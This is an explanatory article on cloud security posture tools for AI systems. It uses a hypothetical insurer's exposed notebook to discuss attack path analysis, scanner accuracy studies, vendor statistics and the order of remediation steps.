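Tools usually store their results as a graph, with points for resources and identities and lines for the connections between them. Prowler builds its graph with Cartography, an open-source program, and attaches its findings to the points. The internet is also a point, with a line to each resource reachable from it. A search for what a role can read goes from the role to its policies, then to the statements in each policy, then to the buckets those statements cover. One of Prowler's built-in searches, "Internet-Exposed EC2 with Sensitive S3 Access", is similar to the rule above, but with a machine rented from Amazon in place of the notebook.

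In these searches, comparing every role in an account with every resource named in a policy takes 600,000 steps if there are 2,000 roles and 300 names. Prowler's guide warns that a search written this way can fail or time out. It recommends collecting the names into one list first, so the number of steps grows with the sum of the two numbers (2,300 here) rather than their product.

Some policies also contain conditions, such as a requirement that requests come from the office network. Prowler stores a condition as plain text, so a search can find a word in it but can't test whether a stranger would meet it. The engineer has to read any condition on a path before concluding that the path is open.

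According to Prowler, an empty result can mean that the pattern is absent, that the scanning identity lacked permission to read something, or that the graph service was unavailable. Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points* calls an empty list "a positive security signal", but Microsoft counts only confirmed paths that begin outside the organisation, so a malicious Python package already installed in the notebook probably wouldn't count as a starting point. An empty list is encouraging only if the engineer has checked that the tool could read everything it needed.

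Vendors also disagree about what counts as reachable from the internet. Rapid7, another seller of posture tools, says in its *Attack Paths* documentation that a machine is public if it accepts traffic from even one internet address, so a notebook that accepts traffic only from the insurer's office would count as public. Microsoft first reads the settings and then sends traffic to the machine to confirm that it is reachable, much like the engineer's outside test.

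### Fourteen findings at the insurer

Suppose the insurer runs a posture tool halfway through the engineer's repairs. The gateway, tool server and vector database now require proper credentials, and the key pasted into the notebook no longer works. The engineer has taken the notebook's role out of the data science group but hasn't yet narrowed its default access to all 31 buckets. The data scientist has also given the notebook's machine a public address and switched off the login to give a colleague a demonstration.

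The tool reports 14 findings and sorts them by severity, with the oldest first.

| No. | Severity | Component | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Storage bucket | No customer-managed key |
| 2 | High | Log | No customer-managed key |
| 3 | High | Vector database | No customer-managed key |
| 4 | High | Notebook | No customer-managed key |
| 5 | Medium | Tool server | Ticket-system token is over 180 days old |
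| 6 | Medium | Notebook | Role can read all 31 buckets |
| 7 | Medium | Build pipeline | Stores a long-lived release credential |
| 8 | Medium | AI gateway | Accepts connections from any internet address |
| 9 | Medium | Tool server | Accepts connections from any internet address |
| 10 | Medium | Notebook | Login switched off |
| 11 | Medium | Notebook | Accepts connections from any internet address |
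| 12 | Low | Storage bucket | Access logging off |
| 13 | Low | Vector database | Search logging off |
| 14 | Low | Providers' APIs | One key is over a year old |

Findings 6, 10 and 11 form a path that meets all four conditions for a successful read. Anyone on the internet can reach the notebook, open it without a login and run code under a role that can read the letters, which the storage service then decrypts automatically.

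None of the three alone would let a stranger read the letters. The gateway and the tool server also accept connections from any address, but they require a credential. A notebook without a login is far less dangerous on a private network, and a role with too many permissions does little harm while only the data scientist can use it.

An engineer working down the list would create four encryption keys before reaching any part of the path. On Amazon's storage, the new key for the letters' bucket could block the path only if the engineer also stopped the notebook's role from using it, and finding 1 doesn't include that step. Finding 11 has the same wording as findings 8 and 9, so the engineer could easily dismiss it as another intentionally public server.

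Removing any one of the three links closes the path. The quickest fix is to remove the public address, which takes the engineer a minute, but turning the login back on would also work. Narrowing the role to its sample folder would protect the 40,000 letters, although a stranger could still read the 500 samples. The engineer should also narrow the role after removing the address, because a malicious package could get into the notebook without a public address.

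If the vector database still had no password, a second path would run from the notebook across the private network to the passages. Narrowing the role would leave that path open, while removing the public address would close both. A point that several paths share is called a choke point, and it is usually the best place to start.

### Ranking the paths

AWS's *Determining the severity level of an exposure finding* shows how a tool can rank such a combination. Security Hub sets a starting severity by estimating how likely an attacker is to exploit a resource, then raises it one level if the potential impact is high or lowers it one level if the impact is low. If the likelihood for the notebook were high, its access to all the letters would raise the severity from high to critical. Taking the notebook off the internet might reduce the likelihood to low, and the same impact would then give a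 severity of medium. Security Hub added this analysis of impact in July 2026, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Security Hub Adds Impact Analysis to Prioritize Security Findings* (2026).

High impact alone never creates an exposure finding. A role that can read every bucket would be missing from the list if the machine using it had no other weakness, so the engineer would have to look for unnecessary permissions separately. AWS's *Exposure findings in Security Hub* says the service can display a role's unused permissions beside a finding, but only as background.

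The insurer's notebook could be ranked because it runs on an ordinary rented machine. In July 2026, Classmethod's *AWS Security Hubの「露出」検出結果で潜在リスクを可視化してみた*, a Japanese guide to the feature, listed nine resource types that can have these combined findings. SageMaker notebooks, which Amazon manages, were not among them, so a company using them would get only the single-setting results.

### Templates, live settings and drift

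Many companies create cloud resources from templates, which are text files listing the settings each resource should have. A scanner can check a template before anyone releases it. For example, a Datadog rule for Terraform, a widely used template system, reports any SageMaker notebook whose template has no encryption key.

Early warning is especially useful for notebooks, because some of their settings are permanent. AWS's SageMaker documentation says customers can't change a notebook's direct internet access after creating it. Prowler's *AWS SageMaker notebook instance is not configured with data encryption at rest* says the same about adding encryption. The fix is one line in the template before release, but afterwards the data scientist has to save any work, delete the notebook and create a new one.

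Rule titles need checking here too, because that Prowler page and a similar one from AWS refer to notebooks but give template examples for endpoint configurations. A template that passes such a rule may still create a notebook without a customer-managed key. Orca found that notebooks are much less likely than endpoint configurations to have one. The engineer can check whether a rule covers notebooks by scanning a test template that creates a notebook without a key.

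Microsoft's *AI security posture management* lists four template checks for AI services. They cover network access and the use of identities instead of keys, but not encryption or logging.

A template scan can't detect changes made by hand. The insurer's notebook may have a template with no public address and the login on, and that template would still pass every scan during the demonstration. Inspecting the live machine reveals the problem, but only after it exists. The two methods complement each other, but a company that can afford only one should probably inspect live settings, because those are what an attacker encounters.

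Drift is the gradual departure of live settings from the intended ones. A tool can detect it by comparing the live settings with the template or with its own previous results. Comparing them with the template also finds changes that break no rule, such as a new administrator. AWS's *Generating and updating control findings* explains that when Security Hub repeats a check, it creates a new finding if the result has changed and updates the existing one if it hasn't. An investigator can use the dates of these findings to estimate when a setting changed.

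How soon a tool detects a misconfiguration depends on what starts the check. AWS runs some rules on a schedule, some whenever a recorded setting changes, and a few, including the one for public buckets, both ways. The hosted versions of Prowler scan every 24 hours by default. If the data scientist's demonstration lasted two hours, a daily scan would have a one in twelve chance of catching it. If the notebook stayed open, the scan would take 12 hours on average to find it, and attackers usually reached Amazon's decoys much sooner than that. For public addresses and logins, a check that runs on every change is therefore much better than a daily scan.

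### What each type of tool covers

Cloud companies, security vendors and open-source projects make posture tools. The table compares four of them using their makers' documentation, which shows what a tool is meant to do but not how well it does it.

| Tool | Type | Clouds in its path or permission analysis | AI components |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Security Hub | Cloud company's own | Amazon | Bedrock, AgentCore and SageMaker; some models and servers that customers run themselves |
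| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Cloud company's own | Azure, Amazon, Google | Azure's AI services, Bedrock, Vertex AI |
| Palo Alto Networks Cortex | Commercial | Amazon, Azure, Google, Oracle | Models, agents and endpoints on three clouds and in connected online applications |
| Prowler | Open source | Amazon | Settings of services such as Bedrock and SageMaker |

The coverage matters most for a company that uses several clouds. If the insurer's notebook ran on Azure and its letters were on Amazon, neither Security Hub nor Prowler's path analysis could show the whole path. Microsoft has also extended Defender to agents built in its Foundry and Copilot Studio products.

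Prowler's advantage is that anyone can read its checks and write new ones. Its package page lists 662 checks for AWS alone. AWS also documents what each of its own rules tests, but Microsoft describes its attack path analysis as a proprietary algorithm. An engineer who expected an attack path and didn't get one would have trouble finding out why.

Much of what vendors sell as AI posture management consists of ordinary cloud checks applied to AI services. AWS's *Security Checks Reference*, which documents a sample tool, includes 13 checks for Bedrock, such as whether any role has full access to the service and whether prompt logging is on. Other checks in the tool cover model quality, such as whether anyone monitors changes in a model's behaviour.

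Information about how AI components connect is the more useful addition. Palo Alto Networks' *Implementing AI Security with Cortex Cloud AI-SPM* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose data source takes in files from an account outside the organization. Whoever owns that account could plant false information in the agent's answers. Palo Alto Networks says traditional tools miss this kind of risk. An ordinary graph search could find it only if the graph recorded which storage bucket supplies the agent's data.

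A tool with an AI label may also miss some AI components. AWS's *AI Inventory in Security Hub* describes a service that looks for models, model-serving programs, one type of agent and calls to outside AI providers. If the insurer ran everything on machines rented from Amazon, the inventory could show the notebook's model and the gateway's calls to both providers. But its categories don't include vector databases, gateways or tool servers. AWS also says the service doesn't yet produce findings for AI resources that customers run themselves, so the inventory could list the notebook's model without reporting anything wrong with its settings.

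## How far to trust a posture tool's findings

If a posture tool reports nothing wrong with the notebook's model, it may have checked the settings and found no fault, or it may never have checked them. The insurer can tell the difference by planting faults and seeing which ones the tool reports.

### Planting faults in a test account

The test needs a separate cloud account with no real data, a low spending limit and no connection to the insurer's other accounts. Some of the planted components will be open to the internet, where attackers may find them within hours.

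The engineer builds a correct version of each component, then makes copies and puts one fault in each, so that it is clear which fault an alarm refers to. The account also needs safe configurations that look like faults.

| Planted fault | Safe look-alike |
|---|---|
| Bucket that anyone can read | Bucket with a public policy that Block Public Access overrides |
| Public vector database without a password | Public vector database with a password |
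| Gateway that accepts the example key | Gateway that accepts only a random key |
| Role that can read every bucket | Role with the same policy, which a company-wide policy cancels |
| Prompt log going to a stranger's bucket | Prompt log going to the insurer's own bucket |

A few faults will probably satisfy the tool's rule but leave the component open, such as a login setting in a file that the program never reads. *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024), a study of seven open-source tools on 60 popular Kubernetes packages, found settings that passed the tools' rules but had no effect. It also found that most of the tools raised false alarms.

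The security company Bishop Fox publishes IAM Vulnerable, a set of 31 faults in permissions on Amazon's cloud. The tool in *CloudLens* (2024) found all 19 that its developers had designed it to cover and missed the other 12. Its detection rate was therefore either 100% or 61%, depending on whether those 12 count. A vendor that quotes a detection rate should be able to list the faults used to measure it.

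Suppose the engineer plants 40 faults and 40 look-alikes, and the tool flags 36 of the faults and two of the look-alikes. An alarm counts as a hit only if it identifies the right component and setting. The tool's recall, the share of real faults it finds, is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Its false alarm rate is two out of 40, or 5%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 36 out of 38, or about 95%.

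The engineer should also record when each fault appeared and when the alarm arrived. Planting faults at different hours matters because a tool that scans daily looks much faster when a fault is introduced just before a scan than just after one. An alarm that takes 20 hours counts as a detection, but it is of little use if the fault exposed a database to the public.

### Why most alarms can still be false

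Suppose the insurer's real accounts contain 2,000 resources, 40 of them exploitable, and the tool performs as it did in the test.

| | Exploitable | Not exploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 98 | 134 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 1,862 | 1,866 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Only 36 of the 134 alarms are real, so precision has fallen from 95% to 27%, even though the tool hasn't become worse. Half of the resources in the test account had a fault, compared with 2% of the real resources, so the tool now has far more safe resources to flag by mistake. A vendor's demonstration account is misleading for the same reason.

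Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would reach only 29% even if the tool found all 40. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to about 64%.

Checking publicly exposed resources first also helps. Microsoft's definition of an exploitable misconfiguration requires public exposure, so all 40 would be in this group. If the group had 300 resources, the same error rates would give 36 real alarms and 13 false ones, so 73% of the alarms would be real. The engineer can then send a harmless request to each flagged address, which would remove most of the remaining false alarms. The other findings should stay on the list at a lower priority, because a malicious package doesn't need public access.

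Once the insurer has fixed the 36 real problems, all 98 remaining alarms will be false. An engineer could correctly dismiss them all, but would be wrong to conclude that the insurer is secure, because four exploitable resources are not on the list.

The test is also imprecise. If the look-alikes were a random sample of safe resources, two false alarms in 40 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. Across 1,960 safe resources, that means between 12 and about 330 false alarms. But the look-alikes are deliberately difficult, so the real rate is probably lower than the 5% measured in the test. Adding a few hundred ordinary, correctly configured resources to the test would give a much better estimate.

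### Independent tests of scanners

No independent test of a commercial AI-SPM product appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from tests of scanners, most of them free, that read build pipelines and templates.

The best of these is *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026). Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, mostly from the research arm of the monitoring company Dynatrace, ran ten scanners with default rules on 241 Kubernetes templates. Each template was secure except for one planted fault, and together they covered 79 types of fault. The table shows six of the scanners.

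| Scanner | Rules | Fault types found | Access-control faults found, of 26 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54.4% | 12 | About 100% |
| Trivy | 169 | 53.2% | 10 | About 100% |
| Polaris | 44 | 51.9% | 7 | 68% |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43.0% | 3 | 55% |
| Checkov | 113 | 38.0% | 5 | About 100% |
| Kubesec | 22 | 24.1% | 2 | About 100% |

The last column follows from each scanner's F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, Kubescape has an F1 of 0.481 and a recall of 0.430, so its precision is 0.55.

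Even the best scanner missed nearly half of the fault types and more than half of those concerning access control. The number of rules was a poor guide to quality, since Polaris found more faults than Kubescape with about a sixth as many rules. The precision figures are probably too high, because a template that produced several alarms counted as a hit if just one was correct, and a template with a single fault gives a scanner few chances to be wrong. Krieger and colleagues also excluded purely commercial products, which may perform differently.

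The scanners' severity ratings also differed. When a template didn't make a program's file system read-only, Kubesec's rating was equivalent to 0.1 out of 10 and kube-score's to 9.5. For 20 of the 79 fault types, the highest and lowest ratings were at least five points apart. So the order of the insurer's 14 findings would depend partly on which tool it had bought.

Build pipeline scanners vary even more. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran nine of them on 2,722 real workflows. Two, poutine and zizmor, look for largely the same weaknesses, but poutine reported 107 places where an attacker might inject a command, and zizmor reported 1,778. This is mainly because poutine looks for specific dangerous patterns, whereas zizmor flags any variable that a workflow inserts into a command.

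Scanners can also report similar totals while counting different things. The same two scanners reported 201 and 196 dangerous triggers, but zizmor flagged the trigger itself, while poutine flagged the trigger together with a risky step. A third scanner, pinny, reported 10,470 unpinned dependencies, about 6% of which were already pinned. The researchers checked 54 workflows by hand and confirmed 448 weaknesses, 330 of them unpinned dependencies. They found that scanners looking for the same weaknesses could differ substantially in both precision and recall.

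Both studies recommend using more than one scanner. Extra scanners find more faults but also add false alarms, so the insurer should probably start with the findings the tools disagree on and work out why.

Raw counts are the least useful result. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) ran three scanners on the same 1,196 AI-written templates and got 14,033 findings from KICS, 14,017 from Checkov and 10,753 from Trivy. Templates written by people averaged 2.66 findings per resource across the three scanners, so some findings are normal. One small AI model, phi3, had the fewest findings because its templates contained almost no infrastructure, yet it had the highest rate per resource. Similarly, the insurer's total could fall because somebody removed the tool's permission to read half the account.

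Experts may also disagree about what matters. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners whether each scenario in a sample posed a meaningful security decision. Their agreement scored 0.059, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The insurer should therefore write down what counts as a fault before testing, or people will argue about the results.

### Language models as detectors

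*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested two language models on 430 configuration scripts from GitHub. The researchers had labelled the scripts by hand and found security problems in 341. When the prompt simply asked for a security analysis, GPT-4o detected 42% of the problems and Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 51%. A prompt with step-by-step instructions raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 58% to 89% and Gemini's from 66% to 74%.

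The averages include some very poor results. Five scripts for one of the two configuration systems gave a program administrator rights by default. GPT-4o found two of them with the simple prompt but only one with the better prompt. In the second case, its precision of 6.7% implies about 14 false alarms. Excessive permissions are among the most important faults in an AI supply chain, so a good overall score isn't enough reason to trust a tool's findings.

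Both models are now old, so the study is little evidence of what current ones can do. Combining a model with ordinary rules may work better than using either alone. *IntelliSA* (2026) uses rules to find as many suspicious settings as possible, then a trained filter to remove false alarms. It scored between 77% and 88% on three types of script, ahead of three rule-based scanners and of Claude-4, Grok-4 and GPT-5 used alone. Training a model on the task also helps. In *GenSIaC* (2025), it raised a small model's F1 score for inspecting templates from 0.17 to 0.73.

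All of these tests used text files, so they don't show how well a model would inspect a live account. In a live account, the model would also have to work out effective permissions and follow connections between components.

### What settings alone cannot show

A perfect scanner would still miss some problems, because the settings it reads would be correct.

| Problem | What the insurer's settings show | What could reveal it |
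|---|---|---|
| A supplier leaves its own database open | An approved connection to the supplier | A canary token in a test prompt |
| An application doesn't check whose ticket it returns | A working login | A request from a second test customer |
| A thief uses a valid key | Normal permissions | Use from an unfamiliar address, or an unexplained bill |
| A trusted package turns malicious | An approved package from its usual publisher | Unexpected connections to outside addresses |

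The insurer's tool can read the insurer's account but not its suppliers'. For example, it could confirm that every request specifies zero data retention, but not that the provider deletes the prompts. An independent audit of the supplier provides some evidence of the supplier's practices, though it may be months old and may not cover the system that handles the insurer's data.

Login logic is usually in an application's code. Mindgard points out that a cloud posture tool can confirm that a bucket is private but can't detect that a model's API accepts requests without authentication. It also says that AI-SPM tools report settings without proving that anyone can exploit them. Mindgard sells the attack testing it recommends, but its argument is sound. A request without credentials would have revealed the disabled login on METR's machine. Some posture tools send such requests, and buyers should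 ask which components a tool tests this way.

Stealing a key changes no settings. The Drift tokens had the same permissions before and after the theft. A posture tool could therefore have shown how much a thief would be able to read, but it could not have detected the theft, which requires logs.

A package can turn malicious without any change to the insurer's files. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular build step on GitHub, and compromised tens of thousands of workflows that hadn't pinned it. In March 2026 an attacker similarly altered a build step from the security company Xygeni and gained remote control of the machines that ran it. A scanner could have warned beforehand that the workflows weren't pinned, but it would have given the same warning whether the step's code was safe or malicious.

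### Orca's five insecure defaults

Buyers often first learn about a tool from its maker's statistics. These deserve as much scrutiny as the tool's alerts, and simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to find a mistake.

Orca Security says that 80% of organisations using Amazon SageMaker run with all five of its core insecure defaults. The same report also gives the share for each default.

| Default setting | Share of SageMaker organisations |
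|---|---|
| No customer-managed key | 78.3% |
| Notebook users have full control of the machine | 75.8% |
| Notebook connects directly to the internet | 74.6% |
| No custom private network | 70.8% |
| Version 2 of the metadata service not configured | 47.9% |

If the percentages share a denominator, at most 47.9% of organisations can have all five defaults, because that is the share with the rarest one, and the overlap could be much smaller. If the settings were independent, about 15% of organisations would have all five. The true figure is probably higher than 15%, because a company that leaves one default alone is likely to leave others alone too. The 80% might be the share with at least one of the defaults, which must be at least 78.3%.

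The report also gives two different figures for the share of organisations whose SageMaker buckets have predictable names, 86% and 92.9%. The higher figure matches the one it gives for Vertex AI customers without their own encryption keys, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong place.

Orca says customers have left 99.9% of fixable alerts about AI packages unpatched (104,284 of 104,390). Like Orca's headline about encryption, this figure can be arithmetically correct and still mean very little. If an alert disappears when somebody installs the fix, almost every alert in the system will be unpatched at any given moment, however quickly customers work. The time between an alert and its fix would be more informative.

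The table is still good evidence that four of the five defaults remain common among Orca's customers, at 70% to 78%, and that people often don't change the settings a cloud company ships. The share giving notebook users full control of the machine has fallen from 98% in Orca's 2024 report. But the table doesn't show how many organisations have a complete attack path.

### IBM's 92%

According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. The figure was 97% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). Mindgard says AI-SPM exists to close this gap.

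The 92% figure alone doesn't show that lacking controls makes a breach more likely. If 92% of organisations without a breach also lacked those controls, there would be no connection. IBM's study can't provide that comparison, because all 602 organisations in it had suffered a breach of some kind.

The study's figures allow a rough comparison between organisations with AI-related breaches and those with other kinds. Of the 602 organisations, about 21%, or 126, had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those, or 116, lacked AI access controls. Only 40% of all 602 used access controls on AI models and data, so about 361 did not. If both questions measured the same thing, 245 of the 476 organisations with other kinds of breach, or 51%, lacked controls.

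The gap between 92% and 51% may not reflect a real association, because the two figures come from different questions. Having "proper" controls is a stricter standard than having any controls, and people who have just had an AI breach are more likely to judge their controls inadequate. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the answers are self-reported, that the sample isn't statistical, and that nobody tested whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. It also notes that IBM sells products that the findings favour.

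IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) lists cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins as the two most common causes of AI breaches, at 27% each. Each figure represents only about 34 organisations, so the exact ranking of these causes against less common ones is uncertain. Even so, the study supports checking ordinary cloud settings and connections before buying defences against more exotic attacks on models. It doesn't show that a posture tool would have prevented any of those breaches, because IBM's published figures don't compare organisations with and without one.

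## Fixing misconfigurations and proving them fixed

The insurer's engineer has more findings than one person can fix in a day, so the order of repair matters. A sensible order is:

1. Close public access.
2. Revoke any credential an outsider could have copied.
3. Cut unnecessary permissions.
4. Restore missing logs.
5. Improve the management of encryption keys.

Closing public access comes first because anyone can exploit it and the fix often takes minutes. Microsoft, which sells a product that looks for misconfigurations, reports that more than half of the exploitations of cloud-native workloads in its data, including AI applications, stem from them. Revoking keys comes second because any keys copied while a gateway was open can still work after it closes. Replacing them before closing the gateway could expose the new keys too.

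Narrower permissions then limit what the next intruder can do. Logging comes fourth because it doesn't stop intruders. New encryption keys come last because the cloud provider already encrypts the insurer's storage.

The order isn't strict. If a log takes five minutes to switch on, the engineer should do that first, because the log will help with revocation. After blocking public access to a machine, the engineer should copy its disk and logs before rebuilding it, since they may be the only evidence of who got in.

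Orca Security recommends a different order. Its list for the first 30 days puts replacing exposed keys third, after two software updates. Its list for days 30 to 90 starts with customer-managed encryption keys and puts checking access to vector databases third. A company following this order could spend weeks creating encryption keys while strangers searched an open vector database.

### Ranking four findings

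The table ranks four of the posture tool's 14 findings by who could exploit them, what data is at stake and how much work the repair takes.

| Order | Finding | Tool's severity | Who could exploit it | Data at stake | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notebook accepts connections from any address | Medium | Anyone, because the login is off | All 40,000 letters | One minute |
| 2 | Notebook's role can read all 31 buckets | Medium | Anyone who gets code into the notebook | All 40,000 letters | An hour, with a test run |
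| 3 | Vector database doesn't log searches | Low | Nobody directly | Evidence of which passages a thief read | Half an hour |
| 4 | Letters' bucket has no customer-managed key | High | Only someone who can already read the bucket | All 40,000 letters | Several days |

The tool listed the missing encryption key first and the public notebook eleventh, because it scored each setting separately. Neither of the last two findings lets a stranger in, so the order of fixing them depends on how much work each takes. To add the key safely, the engineer has to find every program that reads the letters and give it permission to use the key.

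In June, CISA (2026) used a similar ranking when it told US federal agencies to fix high-risk software vulnerabilities quickly and defer lower-risk ones. CyberScoop lists the four criteria: public exposure, an attack that criminals can fully automate, control over the system, and evidence of real attacks. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. They have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

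The order covers software flaws, not settings, but a public gateway that accepts an example administrator key would probably meet all four criteria. Even three days would be too slow for the gateway, since attackers usually reached Amazon's decoys within two hours.

### Revoking a key

The insurer's gateway accepted the example key until the engineer fixed it, so the insurer has to assume that somebody copied its keys for both model providers. For each provider, the engineer can work through these steps:

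1. **Find every user of the key.** The gateway uses it, but an old script or the notebook might too. The provider's usage records may show requests that didn't come from the gateway.
2. **Issue a replacement.** The new key should have a spending limit and only the permissions the gateway needs.
3. **Switch the services over.** Some programs read a key only when they start, so they need a restart. The old key's legitimate use should then fall to zero.
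4. **Revoke the old key** in the provider's own settings.
5. **Confirm that the provider refuses it.** The engineer sends a small request with the old key and checks that the reply is an authentication error. An error about spending limits would mean the key is still valid. It is worth trying again an hour later, in case part of the provider's system hadn't yet registered the change.
6. **Search the logs for its use.** The search should start when the gateway first became public, even if that was months before anyone noticed.

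The last step must also cover anything the thief created. Someone with an administrator key can often issue more keys, which may keep working after the first one stops. If the gateway was open for six months and the logs go back only 30 days, the engineer should record the other five months as unknown.

If somebody is already misusing the key, the engineer should revoke it before switching the services over and accept an outage. At the $100,000 a day that some LLMjacking victims lost, leaving the key active during a two-hour switch would cost more than $8,000. Revoking a key that gives access to customers' letters is even more urgent, because the insurer can't get stolen letters back.

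Temporary credentials need a different method. A visitor to the public notebook could have copied its role's token, which may work for hours after the notebook is closed. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can add a rule that blocks all of the role's sessions that began before a chosen time.

Deleting a key from a code repository doesn't revoke it, because the provider checks keys against its own list. The key also remains in earlier versions of the code and in every downloaded copy. Orca says automated programs continuously search public repositories for credentials. LiteLLM's master key still worked in October, Martin reports, because the company had only removed the file.

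After an attack, it can be hard to decide how many credentials to replace. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, written after the March attack, recommends revoking the credentials on affected machines, then checking the logs of model providers and cloud accounts for signs that those credentials were used. Wang reports that in October LiteLLM traced the tokens it thought the attacker could have reached, but decided to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier anyway. Revoking everything is a lot of work, but it is safer when the investigation might have missed something.

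### Stopping a fault from coming back

If the data scientist can make the notebook public again next week, the engineer has fixed only one instance of the problem. A company-wide policy can forbid the setting, even for the administrators of individual accounts. The insurer could use one to forbid public buckets, notebooks with public addresses and new long-lived keys.

A policy can also block whole services. Orca's largest source of AI-related alerts is unauthorised roles with permissions for guardrails on Amazon Bedrock, and most of the affected organisations haven't deployed Bedrock. A policy forbidding Bedrock would barely disrupt their work, and it would stop anyone with a stolen credential from running models there.

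These policies usually block new actions without undoing old ones, so a bucket that is already public can stay public. To test a policy, the engineer can use an administrator's account to try to make an empty test bucket public.

Templates with safe defaults reduce the need for refusals. The insurer's notebook template should require a login, have no public address and come with the encryption key already set. It should also offer a safe way to give a demonstration, such as a temporary login for a colleague. Otherwise, the next person in a hurry will probably look for a way around the rule.

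A software maker can change defaults for existing users too. LiteLLM lets users set up "pass-through" addresses, which forward requests to another service. These addresses used to accept requests from anyone if the configuration didn't mention authentication. Since version 1.84.0, the same configuration has required a key. LiteLLM also made the authentication option available in the free version.

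The new default takes effect when a customer upgrades, even if nobody edits the configuration. This makes it more effective than Supabase's new default, which leaves existing tables unchanged. Upgrading can also break programs that called the address without a key, so LiteLLM's release notes explain who is affected and how to restore the old behaviour. The engineer should search for that workaround, because someone may have used it to end an outage and forgotten it.

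Some exceptions are necessary. Each one needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and the setting should change back automatically on that date because an email reminder is easy to ignore. The more dangerous the exception, the sooner it should expire. Two hours is enough for a demonstration. A 30-day limit would not have helped LiteLLM, because an attacker exploited its relaxed release rule in the same week the company introduced it.

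As the last safeguard, the build pipeline can scan each template before release and block any that breaks a rule. It should block releases for only a few serious faults, such as a public service without a login, and give warnings for the rest. If most blocks are false alarms, developers will ask for a way to skip the check.

### When a tool should make the repair

Many posture tools can correct a setting as soon as they find a fault. Automatic correction could close the notebook within minutes, even overnight, but it could also shut down a service that was working as intended.

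The decision depends on the chance that an alarm is real and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *D* the expected loss from leaving a real fault until somebody can look at it, and *B* the cost of breaking a correctly configured service. Automatic repair is worthwhile when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*)

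Suppose *D* is $20,000. Wrongly closing a notebook might cost $500 of a data scientist's time, so automatic repair makes sense if more than about 2% of alarms are real. Wrongly closing the gateway might cost $180,000 in lost business, which raises the threshold to 90%.

In the earlier example, 27% of all alarms were real, as were 73% of the alarms about publicly exposed resources. The tool should therefore close notebooks automatically but alert a person about the gateway. If it first sends the gateway a harmless request without a valid key and the gateway answers it, the probability that the alarm is real might rise above 90%, and repairing the gateway automatically would be reasonable too.

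A repair can also fail in ways that are hard to predict. For about three hours in February 2026, LiteLLM gateways rejected requests for new Anthropic models, even from keys permitted to use every Anthropic model, because the gateways' internal list of Anthropic models hadn't been updated.

A test on a healthy system would have missed the credential-masking fault behind LiteLLM's September outages. LiteLLM had written a fix before it released the affected stable version, but left the fix out. The insurer should apply a repair to one service first, watch for errors and keep a quick way to reverse it.

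A repair tool needs permission to change settings, which makes its identity more valuable to an attacker than a read-only one. The tool should have a separate identity that can, for example, remove public addresses but not add them. Somebody also has to correct the deployment template, or the next release will restore the fault, and the tool and the pipeline will keep undoing each other's changes.

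### Evidence that fixes last

The best available figures come from Orca's 2024 and 2026 reports on customers using Amazon SageMaker.

| Fault | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook users have full control of the machine (root access) | 98% | 75.8% |
| Version 2 of the metadata service not configured | 77% | 47.9% |
| Predictable bucket name | 45% | 86% |

The rates of the first two faults fell by 22 and 29 percentage points. Orca credits "targeted remediation" but doesn't show that the same organisations changed their settings. New customers with better settings, or a change in what Amazon's tools create, could have caused the same fall. But the figures may understate the work done if a company that fixed 99 of its 100 notebooks still counts as having the fault.

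Orca also says companies can make both changes to existing notebooks without downtime. The insurer should test this on an unimportant notebook first, because Amazon has generally required customers to stop a notebook before changing its settings.

The problem of predictable bucket names got worse even though Amazon added random characters to its default names. The old default names contain only the word "sagemaker", the region and the account number, so a stranger can guess them. A guessable name makes a public bucket easier to find, though it doesn't make a bucket public. Orca says most organisations using SageMaker still use predictable bucket names, including organisations that created buckets after Amazon's change.

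Old buckets explain part of this, because one is enough to put a company in the 86%, but they don't explain why the share nearly doubled. Scripts that specify the old name would bypass the new default, which could account for some of the increase, and Orca's sample may also have changed.

Orca advises customers to rename these buckets, but Amazon doesn't allow that. The insurer would have to create a new bucket, copy the files and update every program that uses the old name. It should probably keep the old bucket, empty and private, so that nobody else can claim the name and receive files from a program the insurer forgot to update.

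Mage AI's new default is a clearer success because new installations now require a login even if the user does nothing. But installations running older versions stay open until their owners upgrade or turn on authentication. Microsoft does not report how many installations were open before and after the change, so it is unclear how many users the change has protected.

Advice alone seems to achieve less. According to Orca, Microsoft has discouraged key-based login for several years, yet nearly all of Orca's Azure OpenAI customers still have it enabled. Software updates show a similar problem. Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, says organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. I therefore expect a safe default that reaches existing installations to last longer than a fix that each customer has to remember to make.

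### Official guidance and the records to keep

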